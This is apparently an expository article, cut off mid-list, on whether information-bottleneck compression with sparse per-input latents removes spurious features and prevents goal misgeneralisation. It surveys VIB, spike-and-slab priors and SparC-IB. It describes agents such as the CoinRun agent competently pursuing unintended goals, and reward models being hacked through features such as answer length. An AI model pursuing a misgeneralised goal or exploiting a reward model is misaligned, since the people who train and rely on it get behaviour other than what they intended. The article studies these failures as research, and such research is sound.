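# Information-bottleneck compression with sparse per-input latents as a remedy for spurious features and goal misgeneralisation

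## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

A machine-learning model can score well in training by relying on input features that merely accompany the right answer. If those features later no longer accompany the right answer, the model makes mistakes, and a model that takes actions may competently pursue a goal that nobody intended. One proposed remedy, the information bottleneck, compresses the model's internal code by rewarding accurate predictions and penalising the amount of information about the input that the code retains. A later variant also lets each input use only as many dimensions of the code as it needs. The hope is that compression will remove misleading features along with other information the model doesn't need.

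The usual example of a misleading feature is the pasture behind a cow. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels in photographs where most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. The network learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) documented the same kind of failure in a commercial image recogniser, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that many models base their predictions on context.

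The best-known example of an agent learning the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

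### Measuring what a model keeps

X is the input (a photograph) and Y is the target (the label "cow" or "camel"). The latent representation Z is the internal code, usually a list of numbers, that the model computes from X and uses to predict Y. In most bottleneck models Z is partly random, because the network maps each input to a probability distribution over codes and draws one from it. Since the model computes Z from X alone, Z cannot hold more information about Y than X does.

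Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it. For a variable A with possible values a, the entropy is H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a). Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A) is the uncertainty about A and H(A|B) is the average uncertainty that remains once B is known. Suppose A is a fair coin flip and B is a friend's report of it, correct nine times in ten. Then H(A) is 1 bit and H(A|B) is 0.469 bits, so I(A;B) is 0.531 bits. It would be 1 bit if the report were always correct, and 0 if the report were independent of the flip.

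The information bottleneck chooses Z to maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z). The first term rewards predictive information, and the second penalises information about the input, regardless of what that information concerns. A larger weight β means more compression.

### Nuisances and spurious features

A distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use follow a different distribution from its training data. Whether a feature is harmless or dangerous depends on how it relates to the target before the shift and how it behaves under the shift. Much of the case for compression depends on distinguishing two kinds of unwanted feature.

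Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as any variable n that affects the input but is statistically independent of the target, so that I(Y;n) = 0. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses the word in the same way. Camera tilt would be a nuisance if it did not depend on whether the photo showed a cow or a camel. A spurious feature, or shortcut, such as the green pasture, does predict the target in training, but its relation to the target changes under the shift. Arjovsky and colleagues informally call a correlation spurious if there is no reason to expect it to hold in the same form in later data.

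Suppose half the photographs show cows and half show camels, and nine in ten of each animal appear in their usual habitat, cows on grass and camels on sand. The background then carries 0.531 bits about the label, more than half of the label's one bit. If only eight in ten appear in their usual habitat, it carries 0.278 bits. The camera tilt carries zero bits in both cases. A code that drops the tilt therefore loses no predictive information, whereas a code that drops the background loses some unless the animal's shape already supplies it. If the habitats are reversed, so that nine in ten cows stand on sand and nine in ten camels on grass, the background again carries 0.531 bits, but a classifier that has learned "green means cow" is right only one time in ten. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other in a given distribution, but does not measure whether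 that dependence will last when the distribution changes.

A core feature, which many papers call an invariant feature, is one whose relation to the target Y stays the same across all the distributions of interest. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) defines this more precisely using environments, which are data sets collected under different conditions, such as photographs from different countries. A feature is invariant if it has some predictive power and the expected value of Y given the feature is the same in every environment. It is spurious if it depends on Y in at least some environments and the expected value of Y given the feature varies between environments. Both definitions refer to a family of distributions, including some the model has not been trained on, so a single training set is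 not enough to determine whether a feature is invariant or spurious.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example in which the spurious feature predicts the target much better than the core feature does. X₁ is a random variable with variance σ², the target Y is X₁ plus noise of the same variance, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ is therefore a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 for any σ², which makes X₁ the core feature. Regressing Y on both gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). When σ² = 10, these weights are about 0.09 and 0.91, and the mean squared error is about 0.9, compared with 10 using X₁ alone. If a new environment fixes X₂ at a million, the predictions of the regression on both features are off by roughly 900,000, while the regression on X₁ alone is unaffected.

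In this example the core feature X₁ is only partially informative, because X₂ adds information about the target even when X₁ is known. Core features are fully informative when the rest of the input adds no information about the target once they are known. Ahuja and colleagues think the core features in most human-labelled data sets are fully informative, because labellers look at the animal or the digit and ignore the background. They allow for exceptions, such as an object so blurred that the labeller uses the scenery instead.

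Papers define "nuisance" in different ways. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call the background behind an animal a nuisance because it predicts the label in training, and *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) applies the word to any feature whose relationship with the label changes. Under Achille and Soatto's definition, a background that predicts the label cannot be a nuisance. A theorem about nuisances in their sense therefore does not necessarily hold for nuisances in the other sense.

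Achille and Soatto slightly blur the distinction between nuisances and spurious features. They want a code that ignores nuisances so that the classifier will not overfit to "spurious correlations" between nuisances and labels in the training set. But if a variable is independent of the label, any such correlation is an accident of a finite sample. Among a hundred photographs, the tilted ones may happen to show more cows, but this correlation fades with a million photographs. The correlation between cows and pasture would persist however many photographs of the same kind were added, because cows graze there.

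### From a wrong feature to a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal after a distribution shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this failure from goal misspecification, in which developers give the system an imperfect proxy for what they want. The reward in CoinRun was correctly specified, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin, but the agent still learned to go to the end of the level (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

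Goal misgeneralisation also requires the system to act competently in the new setting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) contrasts it with capability misgeneralisation, where the system acts incompetently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and collected repeated penalties.

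The formal definitions differ somewhat. Langosco and colleagues limit theirs to reinforcement learning (training by reward), and require that the agent earn little reward while its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some objective than like an arbitrary policy. Shah and colleagues cover any learning system, and add that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would make it perform the task. They treat a goal as a description that fits the model's behaviour, which the model need not represent internally. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses what the two definitions share, competent behaviour towards an unintended goal.

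The coin and the cow examples both involve a stand-in that works well until the shift. Langosco and colleagues draw this comparison, noting that several correlated features of the environment predict reward in training, much as animal and landscape both predict the label. The right-hand end of the level corresponds to the pasture. Shah and colleagues describe the general situation as one where two settings of a model's parameters perform equally well in training but differently afterwards, so the outcome depends on chance and on the model's inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others. A bottleneck can be understood as an inductive bias that developers add on purpose, in the hope that the model will learn the intended solution.

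### The four premises

The argument that sparse compression prevents wrong goals needs four premises:

1. Training with an information bottleneck discards input information that the model does not need for predicting the target.
2. Spurious features are among what it discards.
3. Letting each input choose its own number of latent dimensions discards them better than a code of fixed size does.
4. A model without the spurious feature pursues the intended goal after the shift.

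The hypothesis combines claims that different researchers have argued for, and none of the works below includes all of them.

Premise 1 comes from information theory. Achille and Soatto prove that, among codes that keep all of the input's information about the target, the one with the least information about the input is also the least sensitive to nuisances. They mean nuisances in the strict sense, so the result covers the camera tilt but doesn't settle the case of the pasture.

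Researchers who build reward models come closest to asserting premise 2. A reward model learns from human preferences to score a language model's answers, and those scores then guide the language model's further training. *InfoRM* (2024) put a bottleneck inside a reward model to discard details irrelevant to human preference. In an extended version of that work, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) claim that the method filters out "spurious preference-irrelevant features". The phrase conflates spurious features with nuisances, which have no relation to the preference labels. Their leading example is the tendency of reward models to favour longer answers. If the answers that people preferred in the training data also tended to be longer, then length carries information about the labels and is a spurious feature.

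Ahuja and colleagues make a more guarded claim. They prove their guarantees for a bottleneck combined with the requirement that the same predictor be optimal in every training environment. Puli and colleagues give a reason for requiring more than a bottleneck. Any single distribution has one fixed relation between label and input, so the training distribution alone is not enough to discover which correlations are spurious. This directly challenges the simple form of premise 2, because both terms of the bottleneck objective depend only on the training distribution.

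The mechanism in premise 3 comes from *Sparsity-Inducing Categorical Prior Improves Robustness of the Information Bottleneck* by Samaddar, Madireddy and colleagues (2022). Their model, SparC-IB, learns a separate distribution over the number of active dimensions for each input. They reason that too few dimensions limit what the model can represent, while too many let in nuisance information. They make claims about accuracy and robustness to noise, rotation and adversarial attack, but do not claim that the model acquires better goals.

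Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) connect sparse codes with spurious features in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their reward model activates a few latent factors for each answer, though it uses a different kind of prior from SparC-IB. Their claim differs slightly from premise 3, because they credit this per-answer sparsity mainly with separating the factors from one another. They attribute the suppression of spurious correlations mostly to a second sparsity, in the weights that all answers share.

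Counting a code's dimensions is different from counting its bits. Achille and Soatto stress that a code with minimal information need not have few dimensions. Having few dimensions also doesn't guarantee minimal information, because a single coordinate is enough to encode "green or beige".

Premise 4 relies on wrong goals being similar to shortcuts, and it requires more than removing one shortcut. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end and also next to a wall. An agent that could no longer represent "right-hand end" might learn to head for the wall, which is no closer to what its designers wanted. It might also lose information it needs to get past obstacles, which would be a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues also expect that wrongly learned goals will tend to be easier to learn than the intended one, partly because they may use simpler features. If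 a simpler feature also takes fewer bits to encode, compression could favour the wrong goal.

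## What the information bottleneck keeps and what it discards

Whether compression favours the right feature or the wrong one depends on which information about the input is useful enough to justify the bits it takes. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines relevant information as whatever helps to predict a second variable, Y. For a recording of a speech, Y could be the transcript or the speaker's identity. The choice matters because a transcript takes far fewer bits than the recording and keeps every word, but doesn't help to recognise the speaker's voice. Y replaces the distortion function that rate distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, requires the user to supply. That function scores how bad each possible loss is, and nobody knows the right one for speech or images.

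### The trade-off curve and the two meanings of beta

Their problem is to keep a fixed amount of information about Y while using as few bits of X as possible. An equivalent version fixes a budget of r bits and looks for the code that

maximises I(Z;Y) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ r.

Plotting the best achievable I(Z;Y) against r gives the trade-off curve. It starts at zero, climbs, and flattens out. It cannot rise above I(X;Y). It also cannot rise above r, because Z, which is computed from X, never holds more information about Y than about X.

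A constraint like this is awkward to optimise directly, so Tishby and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, β, to move it into the objective. They minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), where β multiplies the prediction term. At β = 0 the best code maps every input to a single point, and as β grows the code becomes arbitrarily detailed. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, put the weight on the compression term instead, as in the objective I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) given earlier. The two objectives have the same solutions when one β is the reciprocal of the other. Samaddar and colleagues use the first form in their introduction and the second in their derivation, so readers have to check which term β multiplies. From here on, β is the weight on compression.

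With that convention, β is the slope of the trade-off curve at the chosen point, so one more bit of code there would add about β bits of predictive information. If the curve is nowhere as steep as β, no information improves prediction enough to justify keeping it, and the best code is a constant.

### Inputs with the same posterior share a code

A code Z is sufficient if it loses no predictive information, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). The input itself is sufficient but wasteful. A minimal sufficient code is the sufficient code with the smallest I(X;Z). Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, describe it as the coarsest sufficient partition of the inputs and note that it is a function of every other sufficient code.

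The training posterior p(y|x) is the probability of each label y given the input x, under the training distribution. The posterior given a codeword, p(y|z), is the average of p(y|x) over the inputs that produce z. The predictive information that a code loses is

I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) = the average of D_KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)],

where the average runs over inputs and the codewords they produce. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

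The loss is therefore zero only if p(y|x) equals p(y|z) for every input x that can produce z. Two inputs with different posteriors cannot both match the same p(y|z), so they cannot share a codeword in a sufficient code. Inputs with equal posteriors can share a codeword at no loss, and sharing lowers I(X;Z). The smallest code that loses no predictive information therefore merges exactly the inputs with the same training posterior.

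In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) group two inputs together if and only if p(y|x) is the same for both. They identify this grouping with the bottleneck's solution as the weight on compression goes to zero. They also note that the philosopher Wesley Salmon arrived at essentially the same grouping while trying to explain what causation is.

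To apply the rule to a single feature n, let a be the rest of the input. A code can drop n without loss only if p(y|a,n) = p(y|a) for every combination of a and n that occurs in training. If n shifts the posterior even slightly, for even a few inputs, dropping it loses information. This condition does not depend on whether n's relation to the label will survive a distribution shift. The rule also does not cover combinations that never occur in training, although a trained network will assign them some code.

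Tishby and colleagues' general solution shows what happens under heavier compression. The best code satisfies

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−D_KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)] / β).

The input x appears on the right-hand side only through its posterior, so inputs with equal posteriors get identical codes at every positive β. As β grows, the codes for inputs with similar posteriors also start to overlap, and the code loses some predictive information. The Kullback-Leibler divergence comes out of the derivation as the measure of distortion rather than being chosen in advance, so the choice of Y alone determines which inputs count as similar.

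### A nuisance bit disappears

For example, a dataset might contain four equally common kinds of photograph, in which the animal is cow-shaped or camel-shaped and the camera tilts left or right. The pictures are blurry, so labellers write "cow" for 90% of the cow-shaped animals and 10% of the camel-shaped ones, whatever the tilt. The input carries 2 bits, one for shape and one for tilt. The posterior probability of "cow" depends only on shape and is either 0.9 or 0.1, so the smallest sufficient code needs two codewords, one for each shape.

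| Code Z | I(X;Z) in bits | I(Z;Y) in bits | I(Z;Y) − 0.1 I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and tilt | 2 | 0.531 | 0.331 |
| Shape only | 1 | 0.531 | 0.431 |
| Tilt only | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the tilt removes one bit from the code without worsening prediction, so the shape-only code scores better than the full copy at any positive β. At β = 0, only prediction counts and the two codes tie, so there is no reason to drop the tilt.

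A larger β also removes part of the useful bit. At β = 0.5, the best code encodes the wrong shape about 5% of the time, which reduces I(X;Z) to about 0.70 bits and I(Z;Y) to about 0.41. At β = 0.64 and above, the best code is a constant. A bottleneck can therefore discard a core feature because the penalty is too high, even when no spurious feature competes with it.

### Bits are not difficulty

I(X;Z) measures how much information the code Z carries about the input X, but not how hard Z is to compute. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby observe that if Y is a deterministic function of X, one could shuffle the inputs at random without changing any mutual information. Mutual information alone therefore cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. They propose softening the labels with a little noise, so that p(y|x) depends on an input's distance from the class boundary.

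Suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Each feature alone is independent of the label, so each is a nuisance in the strict sense. But each changes the posterior over the label once the other is known, so a network has to use both. The smallest sufficient code records only whether exactly one feature is present, which takes one bit. The code would also take one bit if the label copied the first feature.

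If a complicated core feature, such as the anatomy that separates cows from camels, determines a binary label, the code can also store the label in one bit and leave out the anatomy. The penalty on I(X;Z) therefore does not favour a feature merely because it is easy to learn. A network may still learn the easy feature first, because gradient descent has its own biases.

### A bound that a neural network can optimise

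These quantities are generally intractable to compute for photographs. Alemi and colleagues name two exceptions, when all the variables are discrete and when they are jointly Gaussian. Their variational information bottleneck (VIB) replaces the exact objective with a lower bound that a network can maximise by gradient descent.

The encoder is a network that maps an input x to a Gaussian distribution p(z|x) with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x), from which the code z is sampled. Because the code depends only on x, the encoder and the data together determine all the other distributions.

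The prediction term can be written as

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)],

where E is the average over the data and the encoder's noise. The true p(y|z) depends on every input that could have produced z, which makes it intractable. Alemi and colleagues put a second network in its place, the decoder q(y|z), which guesses the label from the code. Because D_KL[p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)] cannot be negative, the decoder's average log-probability is never higher than that of the true posterior:

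I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)].

H(Y) is a property of the labels, so training can ignore it. What remains is the usual classification loss with its sign reversed.

The compression term is

I(X;Z) = E[log p(z|x)] − E[log p(z)].

Here p(z) is the overall distribution of codes across all inputs, which is again intractable. Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed prior r(z), usually a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. Because D_KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)] cannot be negative, the substitution can only raise the result:

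I(X;Z) ≤ E[D_KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]].

A lower bound on the first term minus β times an upper bound on the second is a lower bound on the whole objective. Reversing the sign gives the loss to minimise:

E[−log q(y|z)] + β E[D_KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]].

Gradients do not pass through a random draw. Writing the code as z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian, moves the randomness into ε, so ordinary backpropagation can train μ and σ.

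With a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty on each dimension is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats for each input. It is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes the dimension pure noise. Suppose one dimension encodes shape, with mean +1 for cows, −1 for camels, and σ = 0.1. Its penalty is 2.31 nats, or 3.33 bits, although it carries at most 1 bit. The excess is the divergence between the actual distribution of codes across inputs and the prior, and it disappears only when the two match. Raising σ to 0.5 lowers the penalty to 1.18 bits, but a decoder that uses only the sign then gets the shape wrong in about 2% of draws. The penalty therefore works by adding noise to the code. Samaddar and colleagues keep this bound but replace the fixed-size Gaussian prior with a spike-and-slab one.

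Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, with a 256-dimensional code. At β = 0.001 the network misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck. With very small β, the spread σ shrank towards zero and the network overfitted. Once β passed about 0.01, the error rate rose sharply because the code held less than the log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. They note that an earlier method, the variational fair autoencoder, required the user to specify which aspects of the input to ignore, whereas VIB can learn which parts are irrelevant to the training labels.

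### How much information is enough

Shalizi and Crutchfield call the value of β an ad hoc choice. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed a target that would settle it, the minimum necessary information. A code reaches this point when

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).

The code Z must carry at least I(X;Y) bits of information about the input X to predict the label Y as well as X does, and a code that carries more includes some redundant information. If the input determines the label, I(X;Y) equals H(Y), and the target becomes I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = H(Y). For ten equally common digits, H(Y) is 3.32 bits.

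A code can reach the point exactly only when the labels are deterministic. For the blurry photographs, I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits, but a code that keeps all of it has to record the shape, which takes a full bit. No code for those photographs carries more than 0.64 bits about the label for each bit it keeps about the input. Fischer argues that the restriction matters little in practice, since common image data sets give each distinct image a single label.

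Fischer's own objective penalises only the information that the code holds about the input beyond what the label accounts for, I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y). This quantity is zero at the target, so it directly measures how much redundant information remains. Giving it the same weight as prediction corresponds to β = ½ in the ordinary bottleneck, and for deterministic labels a sufficiently powerful model should then reach the target. Fischer warns that VIB may end up below the target, because it controls an upper bound on I(X;Z) and the true value can be lower. The loose bound also makes Alemi and colleagues' results harder to interpret. Their best accuracy came when the bound was roughly 10 to 100 bits, well above 3.32, but we can't tell from the bound alone how much information the code actually held.

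Samaddar and colleagues chose β by this criterion. They trained each model at five values of β between 0.02 and 0.1, plotted I(Z;Y) against I(X;Z) on validation images, and took the value whose point was closest to the target. That gave about 0.08 for MNIST, 0.04 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 0.02 for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes, so H(Y) is 9.97 bits). The validation images come from the same distribution as the training images, so a code can match the target exactly while relying on a feature that stops predicting the label when the distribution changes.

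Fischer expects a model at this point to be more robust both on ordinary test data and against adversarial attacks, where someone alters the input to cause a mistake. For test data, Fischer cites results showing that the gap between information measured on the training set and its true value grows exponentially with the amount of information the code retains, which favours compressed codes. For adversarial attacks, Fischer offers only an intuition and treats the benefit as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

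### When the input determines the label

Deterministic labels make the target attainable, but they cause other problems. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that the trade-off curve then consists of two straight lines. It rises with slope 1 until both quantities equal H(Y), then stays flat. The corner is the minimum necessary information point.

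Their first caveat is that varying β no longer moves the solution along the curve. For any β between 0 and 1,

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y),

and a code that simply copies the label reaches this maximum. Every β in that range therefore gives the corner. At β = 1 all the points on the slope tie. On MNIST, Kolchinsky and colleagues found three kinds of solution: no compression at β = 0, the corner for small positive β, and total collapse once β passed about 0.45. In theory the collapse should have waited until β = 1, and they put the difference down to practical details of the optimisation.

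Their remedy is to square the compression term and maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)². The penalty for an additional bit is then 2β I(X;Z), which rises as the code holds more information, so each β has a single best point even when the trade-off between I(Z;Y) and I(X;Z) is a straight line. In their experiment, the ten digits formed ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. Samaddar and colleagues use the squared term for all the models they compare, so their values of β are on a different scale from Alemi and colleagues'. When information is measured in bits, a squared-term β of 0.08 at I(X;Z) = 3.32 penalises an additional bit as much as an ordinary β of about 0.53.

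The first caveat is fairly mild for the hypothesis that compression removes unneeded features. The hypothesis calls for the smallest code that loses no predictive information, and the corner is that code. Kolchinsky and colleagues say that the ordinary objective finds the corner robustly, because the exact value of β hardly matters. The caveat is a problem for anyone who wants to compress further and give up some prediction in a controlled way.

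The second caveat is that such further compression need not group similar inputs. A code that copies the label with probability α and otherwise outputs 0 lies exactly on the curve, but it compresses by discarding the label at random. Likewise, nothing in the objective favours a code for ImageNet that merges border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots. When Kolchinsky and colleagues reduced MNIST to three clusters, one run gave 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight digits in the third, and other runs grouped them differently. They conclude that finding useful codes generally requires another measure of quality besides the bottleneck. At the corner, the grouping of the training inputs is fixed, because any code there holds the label and nothing else about them.

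The third caveat concerns networks with several layers. If a network classifies every training example correctly, its last hidden layer holds all H(Y) bits about the label, and so must every layer before it. The layers can therefore differ in how much they compress the input, but not in how much information they hold about the label. This contradicts some researchers' earlier suggestion that early layers favour prediction while later ones give up some prediction for more compression.

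These results depend on deterministic labels. Kolchinsky and colleagues list exceptions to this, such as images on which human labellers disagree. But most training sets contain each image only once, with a single label, so the labels in the data are deterministic even where labellers would disagree. When a small amount ε of randomness remains, the three caveats still hold approximately, with errors of order −ε log ε.

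### Do ordinary networks compress anyway?

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that standard training already compresses the input, which might make a special penalty unnecessary. They trained small networks on 4,096 input patterns, using the tanh activation function, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. They sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins to measure information. The hidden layers' information about the input first rose and then, for most of the training, fell. They attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network on small random samples of the data, and believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

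Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result and then replaced tanh with ReLU, a common activation function with no upper limit. The measured information no longer fell in the ReLU layers. They point out that in a network without noise, I(X;Z) is generally infinite for continuous activations, so any finite estimate depends on the bins the researchers chose. As tanh neurons saturate, their outputs pile up in the two end bins and the measured information drops. Training on the full data set at every step, instead of on random samples, produced much the same compression. Some networks that compressed still overfitted.

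*Information Bottleneck* (2021), an exact analysis of quantized networks, recounts the exchange that followed, including the reply that Saxe's team "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Saxe and colleagues answer that their results include linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly after assuming a level of noise. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ReLU networks compressed in some training runs and not in others.

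Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 inputs that affected the target and 70 that did not. A layer's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, although its total information about the input, I(X;Z), showed no compression. Ordinary training can therefore discard some nuisances while I(X;Z) rises.

A VIB network adds noise to its code during training, so I(X;Z) is finite without any binning, and the loss penalises an upper bound on it. Lowering that bound limits the information in the code whatever the activation function and whether or not gradient descent compresses unaided. Saxe and colleagues say their findings leave room for training methods of this kind. The limit applies to the noisy code, but at test time Samaddar and colleagues pass the decoder the mean of the code without the noise, and that mean can carry more information about the input than the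 penalty allowed.

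## Spike-and-slab priors and a latent dimension for each input

Samaddar and colleagues adapted the spike-and-slab prior to let the number of latent dimensions vary between inputs. Statisticians developed this prior to decide which variables belong in a regression. The regression version is easier to follow and shows what kind of feature such a prior can remove.

### Choosing variables for a regression

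A linear regression predicts a target from a weighted sum of input variables. A variable whose weight, or coefficient, is zero has no effect on the prediction. With p candidate variables, there are 2^p subsets that the model could include. A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the coefficients before seeing any data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior.

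*Spike and slab variable selection* (Ishwaran and Rao, 2005) traces the spike-and-slab prior to Lempers in 1971 and to Mitchell and Beauchamp in 1988. Under that early prior, each coefficient is either exactly zero (the spike) or drawn from a flat distribution over a range of values (the slab).

George and McCulloch (1997), in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, describe a version they had introduced in 1993, in which both parts are normal distributions centred on zero. The prior for a coefficient w is

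(1 − γ) N(0, v₀) + γ N(0, v₁),

where γ is a switch that equals 0 or 1, and N(0, v) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. The variance v₀ is small and v₁ is large. The two curves cross at ±δ, where δ² = ln(v₁/v₀) / (1/v₀ − 1/v₁), so the user can set δ to the size below which a coefficient makes no practical difference. With v₀ = 0.0001 and v₁ = 1, δ is about 0.03.

If v₀ is zero, the spike is a point mass again and δ is zero too. George and McCulloch point out that, with enough data, any non-zero coefficient, however small, will then enter the model. With fewer than about 25 variables, a computer can work through all the subsets. For larger problems, George and McCulloch use random simulation, which tends to visit the most probable subsets early.

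Malsiner-Walli and Wagner (2018), in *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, derive a formula for the probability that a switch is on, given the data. In the simplest case the variables are uncorrelated and standardised, the noise variance σ² is known, the spike is a point mass, and the slab is normal with variance cσ². Then

P(γ = 1 | data) = 1 / (1 + e^(h/2) (1 − ω)/ω), with

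h = ln(1 + Nc) − (Nŵ²/σ²) × Nc/(1 + Nc).

Here N is the number of observations, ŵ is the ordinary least-squares estimate of the coefficient, and ω is the prior probability that the switch is on. The term with ŵ² measures the signal in the data. The logarithm is a penalty that grows with the slab's variance.

Suppose σ² = 1, c = 1 and ω = 0.5. With 40 observations, an estimate of zero lowers the probability that the variable belongs in the model from 50% to 14%. An estimate of 0.2 lowers it to 25%, and an estimate of 0.5 raises it to 95%. With 400 observations, an estimate of 0.2 raises it to 99%.

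Suppose the candidate variables describe animal photographs and the target is "cow". Camera tilt has a true coefficient of zero, so its switch becomes more likely to be off as photographs are added. Green pasture has a non-zero coefficient, and its switch becomes more likely to be on, unless the other variables already provide all the information it carries about the label. The method can therefore remove nuisance variables, which don't help to predict the target in the data, but it can't recognise a spurious feature that predicts well.

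When several variables carry much the same information, the selection depends heavily on the form of the prior. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner consider adding a variable to a model that already contains another, where the correlation between the two is r. If the slab has the same correlation structure as the least-squares estimates, the signal term is multiplied by 1 − r², which is 0.19 at r = 0.9, so the new variable may be left out even if it has a real effect. They also simulated 100 data sets of 40 observations, in which neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.8. With the correlated slab, each variable that had no effect reached an inclusion probability above one half in only 2 to 6 of the data sets, compared with 44 to 58 for a slab that treats the coefficients as independent.

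In the 1993 method, badly chosen values of v₀ and v₁ lead to selecting too few or too many variables. To address this, Ishwaran and Rao gave the variance itself a continuous distribution, with a peak near zero and a long right tail, and estimated the overall share of active variables from the data. In a simulation with 400 variables, 105 of which had an effect, the estimates for many of the ineffective variables gathered near zero, while many of the others stayed close to their ordinary values. Ishwaran and Rao call this selective shrinkage. They also observe that the influence of any such prior fades as the sample grows, and they rescale the target to prevent this.

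### Latent coordinates instead of input variables

Malsiner-Walli and Wagner applied the method to 231 psychiatric inpatients to find out what affected the change in their HDL cholesterol during treatment. They considered 27 candidate variables, including 16 drugs or types of drug. With the independent slab, four variables had an inclusion probability above 0.5: HDL at admission (1.00), a drug labelled F (0.81), a drug labelled J (0.68) and body mass index at admission (0.62). Each variable is either included for all 231 patients or excluded for all of them.

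In SparC-IB, the switches act on the coordinates of the latent representation Z, and the model sets them separately for each input. A version for these patients might describe one patient with two coordinates and another with nine. Unlike "drug F", a latent coordinate has no fixed meaning. The network learns what each one encodes, and a single coordinate can mix the animal's shape with its background, so turning off a coordinate is not the same as removing a feature. Samaddar and colleagues looked for meaningful features that the coordinates encoded across all MNIST digits and found none.

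Sample size also matters less than in regression. A regression has one set of coefficients, so the prior counts once while the evidence from N observations accumulates, and the prior's influence fades. In SparC-IB every input has its own code and its own penalty, so doubling the data doubles both the total penalty and the total gain in prediction. More data therefore doesn't make information worth encoding if its weighted penalty exceeds its gain in prediction. The penalty could exclude a shortcut that predicts only weakly. But the pasture in the earlier examples predicts the label nine times in ten, and a penalty high enough to exclude it might also exclude part of the animal's shape.

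### How SparC-IB builds a code

The user fixes a generous maximum number of coordinates, K. Samaddar and colleagues used 100 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,024 for ImageNet. For each input x, the model then works as follows:

1. The encoder outputs K means μⱼ(x), K spreads σⱼ(x), and two positive numbers a(x) and b(x).
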